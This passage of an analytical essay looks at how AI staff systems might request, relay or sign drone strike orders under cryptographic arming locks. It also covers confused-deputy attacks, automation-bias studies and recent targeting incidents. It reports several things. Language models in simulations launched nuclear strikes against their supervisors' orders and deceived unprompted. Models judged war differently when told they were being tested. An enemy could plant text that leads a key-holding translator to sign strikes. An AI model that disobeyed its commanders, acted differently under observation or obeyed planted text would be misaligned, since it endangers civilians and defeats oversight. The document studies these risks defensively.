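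Software that manages requests may also misread the answer. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that automatically generates safety tests for AI agents, covers agents that move from supporting a decision to making it. Its judges mark an episode unsafe if the agent treats a pending approval, silence or an ambiguous reply as consent. A breakdown of 32 cases involving autonomy and authority attributes 26 to weak reasoning about authority and 4 to pressure from an attacker. An agent that mistakes silence for consent can't arm the drone if the commander's own device has to sign, but it can if a database entry marked as approval is enough to make a server sign.

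### Relaying: the machine carries a signed order

Here the commander picks the target and signs the order himself, and the staff system only delivers it. Software is useful for this because it can find a working route when the enemy jams the others and send urgent messages first.

With end-to-end authentication, the drone checks the commander's own signature, so an AI system that relays the order can't alter it. A counter stops the system from reusing an old order.

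The relay still controls whether and when a message arrives. At 06:05 the commander signs order 19. At 06:12 a scout reports that a repair crew from the town is beside the radar, and the commander signs message 20, which cancels the attack. A faulty relay delivers order 19 but holds back message 20, and the drone attacks at 06:20. The order it received is genuine, names the right target, has a fresh counter and is valid for another ten minutes, so it passes all of the drone's checks.

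A rising counter lets the lock detect an old message but not a missing one. If the commander signs five messages for a drone, the relay can deliver any selection of them in order, so the lock would accept 2^5 = 32 different histories, including the one in which nothing arrives. Designers could require consecutive numbers, so that the lock rejects message 20 until it has received 19. That reduces the 32 histories to six, because the relay can then only choose where to stop, after anything from zero to five messages. But a cancellation is usually the last message in its series, so the relay can still suppress it by stopping early. Requiring consecutive numbers also allows one message lost to bad reception to block everything after it.

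Counters don't enforce the sequence of events across several weapons either, because each weapon keeps its own counter. If drone 8 is supposed to jam the radar before drone 7 approaches, a relay that delivers drone 7's order first can send drone 7 into working air defences. Separate time limits for the two drones would prevent this, provided their clocks are synchronized.

If a relay withholds a cancellation, the attack can go ahead. Designers can prevent this by requiring the commander to confirm the attack shortly before it happens. The drone sends a random number to headquarters and attacks only if the commander's device signs that number and returns it within a minute. The relay can't forge the signature, and it can't reuse an old one because the number is new each time. If the commander has changed his mind and doesn't sign, or if the relay withholds a message, the drone doesn't attack.

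Waiting for confirmation makes wanted attacks fail more often. On a link that loses one message in ten at random, one cancelled attack in ten would go ahead under the original scheme because the cancellation is lost. If the drone waits for confirmation, no cancelled attack goes ahead, but its number and the reply each have a 90% chance of arriving, so 19% of the attacks that the commander still wants fail for lack of a reply. A hostile relay or an enemy jammer can raise that figure to 100%. The generals of 1962 feared a weapon that would not arm on a genuine order, so they would probably have chosen to risk the lost cancellation.

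Sending the cancellation by several routes has fewer drawbacks. If three independent routes each lose one message in ten, all three lose the cancellation only once in a thousand. If the same faulty software runs all three, they are no more reliable than a single route. Encryption would also help, because a relay that can't read its messages can't single out the cancellation, as long as all messages are alike in length and timing. But then the relay can't put urgent messages first, which was one reason for using AI there.

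### Issuing: the machine holds a key

Now the staff system has a private key that drone 7 accepts. The system detects the radar, then writes, signs and sends the order, perhaps within a second. The order passes the same checks as before. In the logic of Lampson and colleagues, somebody has configured the lock to accept that this key "speaks for" the commander, so the lock treats the software's order as his.

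The lock still stops an enemy who captures drone 7 from arming it, and it stops another AI system without the key from commanding it. But an order caused by a fault in the machine that holds the key now carries a valid signature. This arrangement also breaks the rule nuclear engineers set for the intent signal, that no machine should store what the weapon needs to arm.

In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, a commentary for the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2025) describe how an AI system could exceed its commander's intent by doing something its makers neither programmed nor anticipated. They call this "insubordination by algorithm". Software that holds a signing key could unlock a weapon without anyone else's code, which an insubordinate lieutenant could not do.

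A system's records would not necessarily reveal a problem with the AI model's reasoning. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a hypothetical system with secure authentication logs, encrypted exchanges and confirmations from an allied headquarters. An auditor who checked every signature would find nothing wrong, even though the model had internally discounted the ally's confirmation and was moving toward a preemptive strike.

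A military could accept this if it had another way to establish that the model would act as intended. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Engineers can thoroughly test the signing device but not yet the model's judgement about what to sign.

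### How a relay ends up with a key

A military that would never choose to give a language model an arming key might still end up doing so, because commanders give broader orders than weapons can carry out directly. In Torges's example, lower levels of command gradually turn "Take and hold this island" into instructions to steer a ship to certain coordinates, prepare the landing craft or engage a particular target.

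The brigade commander's radar is one target within a broader task. The sector has twelve air-defence sites, and he has twelve drones. He signs the sentence "suppress the air defences in this sector" and sends it to the relay. No drone can use it, because each lock requires a weapon number, a position and a time limit. A person or software has to write twelve specific orders, and these need their own signatures because the commander's covers only the sentence he signed. If software writes the orders and sends them without waiting for him, it needs a key to sign them.

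The Pentagon is paying for software that could do this translation. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) reports that its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize in January 2026 for software that directs autonomous vehicles and lets humans command them "through plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". The Pentagon's AI strategy of the same month called for agents that would help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic thinks agents built on language models are the obvious way to meet such a request, and perhaps the only one, but says it is unclear how far militaries have got with them in practice.

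Davidovic gives the example of an agent told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The agent sets itself sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and intercepting them. When a new radar track appears, it reorders those goals without waiting for a human to do so. She argues that the initiative and interpretation that make these agents useful also make human judgement ineffectual in that part of the kill chain. She concludes that militaries can't justifiably use such agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future.

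The commander's sentence leaves many choices open. If thirty objects in the sector might be air-defence sites, there are 30!/(12! × 18!) = 86,493,225 ways to choose twelve of them. Some of those choices omit the radar on the hill, and some include the weather station. The signature on the sentence is the same whichever twelve are chosen. Human staffs have the same latitude when they turn a general's order into tasks, but they don't usually have the arming codes as well, and the officers who receive the tasks can question them.

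The commander could keep the key and sign all twelve orders himself. The cryptography is easy, since his device can sign a single list of the orders and each drone can check that its own order is on the list. But reading the orders at four minutes each takes him 48 minutes, and any launcher that moves in the meantime requires a new order. The software can still only request orders, but the commander can release only fifteen an hour.

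Alternatively, the drones could interpret the broad order themselves. No translator would need a key, and each lock would check the commander's signature. But the signature would cover the words "air defences", and software on the drone would determine which objects those words describe. The drones would also have to agree on a plan for dividing up the sites. If each of the twelve instead picked one of the twelve sites at random, they would attack 12 × (1 − (11/12)^12), or about 7.8, different sites on average. They would miss about four and send more than one drone to some of the others. If one drone makes the plan for all twelve, it becomes a translator, and the others need a way to authenticate its orders.

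The commander can also give the translator a key with limits:

1. The translator creates a pair of keys and sends the public one to the commander.
2. The commander signs a certificate, which declares that orders signed with the matching private key are valid for drones 1 to 12, inside the sector, from 06:00 to 07:00.
3. The translator writes a specific order, signs it and attaches the certificate.
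4. The drone checks the commander's signature on the certificate and the translator's signature on the order. It then checks that the order falls within the certificate's limits.

A thief who steals the translator's key can't use it tomorrow, outside the sector or with drone 13. Within those limits, though, the lock can't distinguish the translator's good orders from its bad ones. If the sector contains a town, the certificate covers the town too. The drone can check a boundary or a time by arithmetic, but to check a restriction to air defences it needs a classifier that recognises them.

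The limited key probably suits commanders best of these remedies, because it keeps the software's speed and imposes some limits that no software error at headquarters can widen. But it provides the least evidence that a human meant any particular strike. A brigade could combine it with human signatures by having the commander sign for the fixed sites, which he can study the day before, and restricting the translator's key to launchers that appear later.

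### The confused deputy

A translator with a key has its own authority but acts on information from many other people. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy explains why this is dangerous with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Users could name a file for its debugging information. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging information. Because the compiler had a licence for that directory, the operating system let it write over the bills.

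The operating system applied its rules correctly, and nobody stole a password. Hardy traced the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the user who ran it. The compiler meant to use the licence for its statistics and the user's authority for the debugging file, but it had no way to specify which authority to use for each.

A translator could make the same mistake with drones. Suppose it has a permanent key that every drone in the brigade accepts. A supply clerk with no authority over strikes files a report describing a warehouse as a missile store that needs immediate attack. If the translator treats the report as an instruction, it signs a strike order with its own key, and the clerk has in effect ordered the strike. An enemy could plant similar text in a document he expects the system to read. Language models are especially exposed because they receive both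 orders and evidence as text. The security company Semgrep expects AI agents to multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates" (*Security Like It's 1977*, 2026).

Tymshare first let programs state which of their two authorities they were using. This made the system more complicated, and some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a resource and permit their holder to use it. The user passes the compiler a capability for his own output file. He has none for the billing file, so he can't direct the compiler to it.

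The brigade can apply the idea by giving the translator a separate limited certificate for each mission instead of a permanent key. Every order would have to include the certificate that permits it. The clerk's report comes with no certificate, so it can't extend the translator's authority to a warehouse in another sector. But if the warehouse is inside the sector during the mission, the commander's certificate already covers it, and the false report may still succeed.

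In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally relate freedom from such attacks to information-flow integrity, roughly the requirement that untrusted input must not influence trusted output. A compiler can nearly meet this requirement when choosing where to write, but a translator choosing targets can't, because its job is to turn evidence about the enemy, some of which the enemy controls, into orders.

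### How language models behaved in simulated crises

Who holds the key matters partly because a model may disobey a human who tells it not to strike. *Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models, including Claude-3.5, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, as autonomous agents in simulations. According to Help Net Security, some of the models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands. The models also practised deception without being asked to, and greater reasoning ability did not remove the problem.

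Even rare disobedience becomes likely over many decisions. If, for illustration, a model struck against orders in 1% of cases, the chance of at least one such strike in 100 independent cases would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A lock whose key only a human holds would block all of those strikes. Xu and colleagues' finding therefore supports keeping the key away from the software, although the models they tested are now several generations old.

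Other experiments put models in the role of a government or its adviser. They give some idea of the requests a key holder might receive, though they don't test obedience to a superior. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. All three models targeted civilian objects. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. An index of the civilian casualties the models tolerated rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A human who approved everything these models proposed would have put valid signatures on unlawful strikes.

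In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 used them in only 17% of its games without a deadline, but in every game with one. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the simulation's random accidents twice turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne can't fully isolate the effect of time pressure. Still, an officer who sets a deadline for a staff system may change what it recommends as well as how fast it answers.

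The recommendation can also vary when nothing important has changed. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the countries and the framing. They asked each question five times, shuffled the options and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23%, depending on the model. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. A commander who sees one draft therefore may not know that the same system would have proposed something else a minute later, but could easily check by asking five times.

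These experiments show how models can behave, but they can't supply failure rates for a fielded system with different training, tools and supervision. Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice format isn't meant to reproduce real use, and no lives are at stake when a model plays a president in a game. Models may also respond to signs of testing. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, collected 12,800 judgements from 20 models on whether to start a war. In half the cases he added a sentence telling the model it was "tested for alignment with human values". Willingness to start the war was lower in every model with the added sentence, and the average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100. The probability of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 with it.

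Chupilkin says that this doesn't establish deception. It does mean that a reassuring result from an open test may not carry over to ordinary use. An alarming result may not carry over either, because a model may treat a war game as fiction. However, AI agents have exceeded their authority in deployment as well as in simulations, including in 2026.

### What the lock excludes in each arrangement

The table assumes that the cryptography is sound, that the order includes the target and a time limit, and that nobody has stolen a key.

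| What the AI system does | What the lock excludes | What the lock leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Requests: it drafts, and a human signs | Any arming that the machine starts without a human signature | A convincing request for the wrong target, or a refused request that the machine submits again in another form |
| Relays: it carries an order that a human has signed | A changed target, a forged order or a replayed one | Delay within the time limit, missing or reordered messages, and a cancellation that never arrives |
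| Issues: it signs with its own key | Orders from anyone without an accepted key, and orders outside the limits of a limited key | Any order the machine signs within its limits, whether the cause is a bug, false information or an aim of its own |

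## Whether the people who release codes catch wrong requests

When an AI staff system can only request a strike, the lock keeps every weapon inert until a human signs. The remaining danger is that the human signs a wrong request. Defenders of arming locks expect the approver to catch most wrong requests, while critics expect him to sign most of them with little scrutiny. Researchers have tested people on similar tasks, and the wars in Gaza and Iran have produced real cases, although the facts of those cases are harder to establish.

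### Thirty wrong attacks with valid codes

The number of wrong attacks that go ahead is

wrong releases = requests × share wrong × share missed.

A request is wrong if the commander would refuse it knowing all the facts, and the approver misses it if he signs it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a staff system sends 1,000 requests, that 5% of them are wrong, and that the approver misses 60% of the wrong ones. Then

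1,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 30

wrong attacks carry valid codes. If he also signs all 950 right requests, the weapons receive 980 valid authorizations.

The ratio that measured the strength of a code can also measure the strength of an approval. This approver signs every right request and 60% of the wrong ones, so he is only about 1.7 times as likely to sign a right request as a wrong one. The ratio for a six-digit code was about 333,000. His review still cuts the proportion of wrong attacks from 5% to about 3.1%. An approver who missed only one wrong request in ten would have a ratio of 10 and would let five wrong attacks through.

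Halving any of the three factors halves the number of wrong attacks, but changing one can also affect the others. An officer on an eight-hour shift can spend nearly five minutes on each of 100 requests, but only 29 seconds on each of 1,000. Getto (2026) argues in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, an opinion piece for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that an operator who must approve a thousand recommendations in a day is no longer deliberating.

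Better software can make approvers less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose engineers reduce the share of wrong requests from 5% to 0.5%, and the approver, who now rarely sees a mistake, misses 90% of them. Out of 1,000 requests, 4.5 wrong attacks go ahead on average, far fewer than the 30 before the improvement. But if the headquarters lets the improved system make ten times as many requests, the number rises to 45, even though a smaller proportion of its attacks are wrong.

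### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people defer to a robot in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 trials, the participant saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

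The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible. The participants did not know that its advice was random.

In the first experiment, 135 people in a laboratory reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 people online did so in 67.3%. When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answer. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time in the laboratory and 65.0% online. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8% in the laboratory and 41.3% online.

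The last figure is worse than chance. Random advice can lower accuracy this much because it contradicts right answers as well as wrong ones. A person whose first answer was right 65% of the time, and who always changed it when contradicted, would end up right only in the 35% of cases where the first answer was wrong.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9% of their identifications when an expressive humanoid disagreed, and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. Participants' own uncertainty mattered more. In the laboratory, people who changed their first answer had rated their confidence in it at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept it.

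Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to model real military targeting. Participants could not look at the marked image again, and the online group rated the robot as more capable at the task than themselves. Deferring to a partner who seems more competent may be reasonable when there is nothing left to check. The results therefore apply best to an approver who cannot check the staff system's identification of the target. An officer who can enlarge the image or telephone a scout may do better.

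### Cadets, civilians and the shape of a wing

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, using a task in which people could check the advice against what they saw. They studied automation bias, which is the tendency to rely on a machine more than it deserves, and its opposite, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

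Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then received a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. Reliance on AI varied with people's background in it, in a pattern the researchers compare to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little overestimate how much they know.

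In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier trials, where participants could check the answer by eye, wrong advice from the algorithm led cadets to switch to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). Both estimates adjust for age, sex, background in AI, trust in AI and scores in the practice rounds.

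This is the best recent evidence for the defenders' side. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, though they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. Fewer than half of the cadets contacted took part, and the civilians had answered three years earlier.

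The cadets' 8.3% understates how many wrong requests they would approve, because it counts only the cadets whom the advice turned. A cadet who had already misidentified the aircraft, and then heard the same wrong answer from the algorithm, had no reason to change his mind. As an approver, he would also have signed a wrong request. If cadets started out wrong 23% of the time, as they did in practice, they would have missed roughly 31% of the wrong recommendations, compared with about 66% for the civilians by the same rough calculation. With 50 wrong requests, the cadets would have approved about 16 wrong attacks and the civilians about 33.

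The cadets also changed their answers more often when the survey described their adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it described the adviser as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was human or artificial made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But the recommendation was right or wrong at random under either description, so the cadets were giving extra weight to a label unrelated to whether the recommendation was right. Officers might give the same weight to a contractor's claims about testing, whether or not the claims are true.

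Training also has limits in the field. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examined incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defences. They concluded that automation bias can cause otherwise knowledgeable people to make crucial and even obvious errors.

Distrusting the machine can be as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own. Training that only made officers more suspicious of software would not have prevented this mistake.

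The experiments measure this opposite mistake poorly. Cadets failed to switch to correct advice in 44.4% of all the easier trials with an algorithm, and civilians in 45.1%. Only about half of those trials included correct advice, so cadets must have kept their first answer in nearly nine out of ten of the trials where the advice was correct. Many of those first answers were presumably already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

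In both experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, so they had something to compare it with. An approver in a command post usually sees the recommendation first and may never form a separate opinion, which probably makes him miss more wrong requests. A headquarters could copy the experiments by showing the approver the unlabeled image and asking what he sees before revealing the staff system's label. This fits research that Kahn and colleagues cite, in which the most effective designs made people verify the machine's output independently. Written explanations are less reliable, because simplistic or mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust.

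### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, an American strike destroyed an elementary school in Minab. Most of the dead were children. Published counts range from more than 150 in Keating (2026), *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, to nearly 200 in Hehir (2026), *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Getto gives over 170.

Keating reports that outdated data in the Maven targeting system probably caused the strike. Hehir, who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, writes that the incident "has been blamed primarily on human error". Both accounts can be true, since people are responsible for keeping a database up to date. Nobody has publicly established whether software picked out the school as a target, what the approver saw, or how long he looked at it. Getto therefore presents the strike only as a possible example of automated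 misidentification.

An approver has little chance of catching an outdated record by reading the request more carefully. If the database still lists a building as military, the label, coordinates and map will all agree. The approver needs evidence from outside the database, such as a photograph taken that week or a call to someone who knows the town. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) advises commanders who use AI for decisions to ask how a system's data is collected and how often it is updated. An officer could ask these questions once about the whole system rather than for each target.

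Keating cites Bloomberg as reporting that the school was one of 1,000 targets that day, in a barrage that Maven made possible. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had weeks to check the school's file, because planners can prepare the opening strikes of a war well in advance. However, early approval also leaves more time for a building's use to change before the strike.

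With that many targets in a day, a disaster can happen even when people check well. Suppose 2% of 1,000 requests are wrong and the approvers catch 95% of those. On average, one wrong attack still goes ahead (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1). One known error among 1,000 strikes is therefore weak evidence of how well the approvers checked, especially as investigators may have missed other errors.

Fewer people now see each target before it reaches the approver. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with twenty people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. If each person on a staff had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of recognising a particular building as a school, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 86% with 2,000 people and 2% with twenty. The real difference must be smaller,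 because nobody in the larger cell saw every target. Still, the larger staff was a safeguard that procedures had never required, and an arming lock cannot replace it.

Reviewing 1,000 targets at four minutes each takes about 67 hours of officers' time, which is feasible over several weeks of planning. But Hehir writes that the United States reportedly aims to carry out 1,000 strikes in an hour. If those targets had only just appeared, 67 approvers would have to work without a pause to keep up.

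Keating reports that after the strike, Palantir, the company behind Maven, upgraded the system to re-review its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This could lower the share of requests that are wrong, provided the second review uses newer information than the first. It doesn't directly reduce the share of wrong requests that approvers miss, and could increase it if officers assume the software has already done the checking.

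### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, a false intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. The report claimed that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme to or through the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

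The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* traces the report to an analyst at Special Operations Command, who gave a chatbot a mix of classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, which went out across the military.

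Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered the chatbot's role in it. They then called the operation off, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*.

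All of these details come from anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. Later articles retell CNN's account and don't confirm it independently. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not determine what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is a source's judgement of what might have followed.

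If the account is accurate, it is evidence in favour of human checking. Software made an error, a second use of software passed it on, and people found it in time to stop an armed operation. An authentication check would not have caught the error, because the orders to intercept the ship presumably came from officers authorised to give them.

The case also counts against human checking, because nobody caught the mistake until the analyst had accepted the finding, the report had circulated, and commanders had sent aircraft. If three people check in succession and each independently misses an error 30% of the time, only 2.7% of errors would get past all three. An error that gets as far as a boarding party suggests that the earlier checkers missed errors more often than that, or that people at each stage assumed somebody before them had checked.

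A single case can't show how often either outcome occurs. Chatbot errors don't make the news if an analyst corrects them at his desk or if nobody discovers them. One of CNN's sources said similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community but gave no numbers.

The second use of AI probably made the error harder to catch, because it made a chatbot's guess look like a standard intelligence report. Officials learned how the analyst had produced the report only when they examined it closely. If the analyst had disclosed the use of generative AI, as Shanahan proposes analysts should, the first reader would have known. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it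 much easier for them to be confident and harder for anyone to see the source.

The officials also had time for a second look, because a ship takes a while to reach and a boarding party can turn back at the last moment. If the same report had led to a missile strike, any second look would have had to come before the launch, and a staff working at the pace of the first day in Iran might not have had time for one.

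Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer in the most famous example of a human catching a machine's error, also had some time to think. In 1983, he discounted a satellite system's warning of an American missile launch and did not report it up the chain of command. Getto points out that Petrov had one alarm to weigh and knew the system was new and untested. He might have acted differently if he had received dozens of high-confidence alerts at once from a system that had usually been right.

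### Errors that a commander has accepted

Critics of human approval often cite Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza to find suspected members of Hamas. According to Keating, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that in the early days of the war, personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for its decisions, despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

Kahn and colleagues think operators probably had more than the few seconds to decide on a strike that early reports claimed. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. Hehir, writing in the same spring, still describes operators in Gaza as spending "mere seconds" on each target, so the question remains open in public debate.

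The remedy depends on which account is right. If operators approved targets without checking them, they missed close to 100% of the wrong ones, and more time or better training could have reduced that share. If commanders had decided that a certain error rate was acceptable, the operators were following policy, and more attentive operators would have made little difference. Suppose a commander allows strikes on everyone the system scores at 90% or higher, and the scores are accurate. He then knows when he sets the threshold that up to one in ten of those targets may be the wrong person.

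An arming lock does not help in either situation. In the second, however, an approver has signed exactly what his commander wanted, so the objection is to what the humans chose, and calling the result a loss of human control is misleading. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction in their conclusion. They warn that procedures can instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and that senior officers would then be responsible for the errors.

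American forces may not yet have explicitly chosen an error rate that commanders will accept. A source familiar with current military policy told CNN that there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties or fire on friendly troops. Without a stated rate, an approver has to guess how certain he should be before he signs, and two approvers in the same headquarters may guess differently.

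### When two people approve

A lock can require two signatures, so a second approver may catch wrong requests that the first one missed. If each approver misses 10% of wrong requests and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). For 50 wrong requests, the expected number of wrong attacks falls from 5 with one approver to 0.5 with two.

The gain shrinks if the two approvers tend to miss the same requests. If each misses a share m, and the correlation between their misses is r (0 for independent mistakes, 1 for identical ones), the share that both miss is

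m² + r × m × (1 − m).

If each officer misses 10% of wrong requests (m = 10%), both will miss 5.5% of them when the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1, the same as a single approver. The correlation will be high if both officers read the same machine-written summary, because whatever makes it convincing to one will usually make it convincing to the other. The signers at Bybit, who all relied on one falsified display, are an extreme case, but an unintentionally wrong summary has much the same effect.

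Nuclear engineers have long worried that the people who release codes will miss wrong requests. In the presentation that set out his rules for the intent signal, Brewer warned that people who check someone else's work usually expect to find few errors, so he expected them to make mistakes far more often than the person who did the work. He also described "social shirking", in which people become less careful because they assume somebody else will make up for it. His other example was overcompensation, in which a factory that adds inspectors may speed up production, or drivers may take more risks in safer cars.

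The table applies these warnings to two approvers who receive 50 wrong requests. The percentages are illustrative.

| Situation | First approver misses | Second approver misses, of what reaches him | Both miss | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent checks | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.5 |
| The second trusts the first | 10% | 50% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Each relies on the other | 20% | 50% | 10% | 5 |
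| Both believe the same misleading summary | 10% | 100% | 10% | 5 |

In the third situation, two approvers let through as many wrong attacks as one careful approver working alone. If the headquarters also doubles the number of requests because it now has two reviewers, the number of wrong attacks doubles from five to ten. Adding the second signature has then led to more wrong attacks, even though every message to the weapons carries twice the cryptographic proof of approval.

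A headquarters can make the approvers more independent by giving them different evidence. One could read the staff system's case for the strike, while the other receives only the coordinates and must find out what is there from recent imagery or from troops nearby. Each should record a decision before learning the other's. Brewer similarly advises making a weapon's safety subsystems different from one another. The second officer might also come from a unit that gains nothing from the strike and can refuse it without annoying his own commander.

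Requiring two approvers to check separate evidence takes more time and means that some correct requests are rejected. If each approver independently rejects 5% of correct requests, the pair rejects 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. At four minutes per review, officers spend 133 hours reviewing 1,000 targets twice, instead of 67 hours reviewing them once, and gathering separate evidence takes longer still. A military might reasonably reserve this procedure for targets near homes or schools, or for strikes that could widen a war, and accept a single approver for a radar on an empty hill.

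A headquarters could estimate the share of wrong requests that approvers miss by mixing requests it knows to be wrong in with the real ones and counting how many the approvers sign. If they sign 12 out of 20, the best estimate of the share missed is 60%, although with so few trials the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Planted errors would also counter the expectation that Brewer described, since an approver who knows that some requests are false has a reason to look for them. The risk is that an approver signs a planted request and a weapon acts on it. To prevent this, each planted request can name a weapon number that no lock in the force will accept, as long as the approver can't recognise the number as false.

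## How much force one authorization covers

If a headquarters receives more requests than its approvers can review, it could have them sign less often. Suppose a brigade expects its ten reusable drones to make forty attacks between 10:00 and 18:00. The commander could sign a separate authorization for each attack, or he could sign one standing authorization, which covers many later attacks or a period of time. It might permit the ten drones to make up to forty attacks on rocket launchers in one sector until 18:00.

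Each lock checks the commander's signature with the same public key whether it authorizes one shot or a month of attacks, and the signature is equally hard to forge in both cases. But a standing authorization gives a human only one chance to refuse, before the first drone takes off, instead of the forty chances that forty separate authorizations would give him.

What he decides on that one occasion depends on how the authorization identifies the targets. If it lists forty positions, he can still examine each of them, but at four minutes each he spends the same two hours and forty minutes as before. Signing once hardly reduces his work, and he has to do it earlier, from a list that goes out of date. He saves time only if the authorization describes a class of targets, such as rocket launchers in the sector, because he then examines no individual targets and leaves software to choose them.

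### Targets that change after the signature

Suppose the commander signs a list of forty targets that he has checked carefully. In any hour, each target has a 2% chance of changing in a way that would make him refuse it, such as a family moving into an empty building. The chance that he would still approve a given target after t hours is 0.98^t, which is 98% after one hour, 85% after eight and 62% after a day.

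The table shows how many of the forty attacks would, on average, hit a changed target if the drones spread them evenly over the eight hours. It doesn't include the time the checks take.

| When the commander checks and signs | Signatures | Attacks on changed targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes before each attack | 40 | 0.1 |
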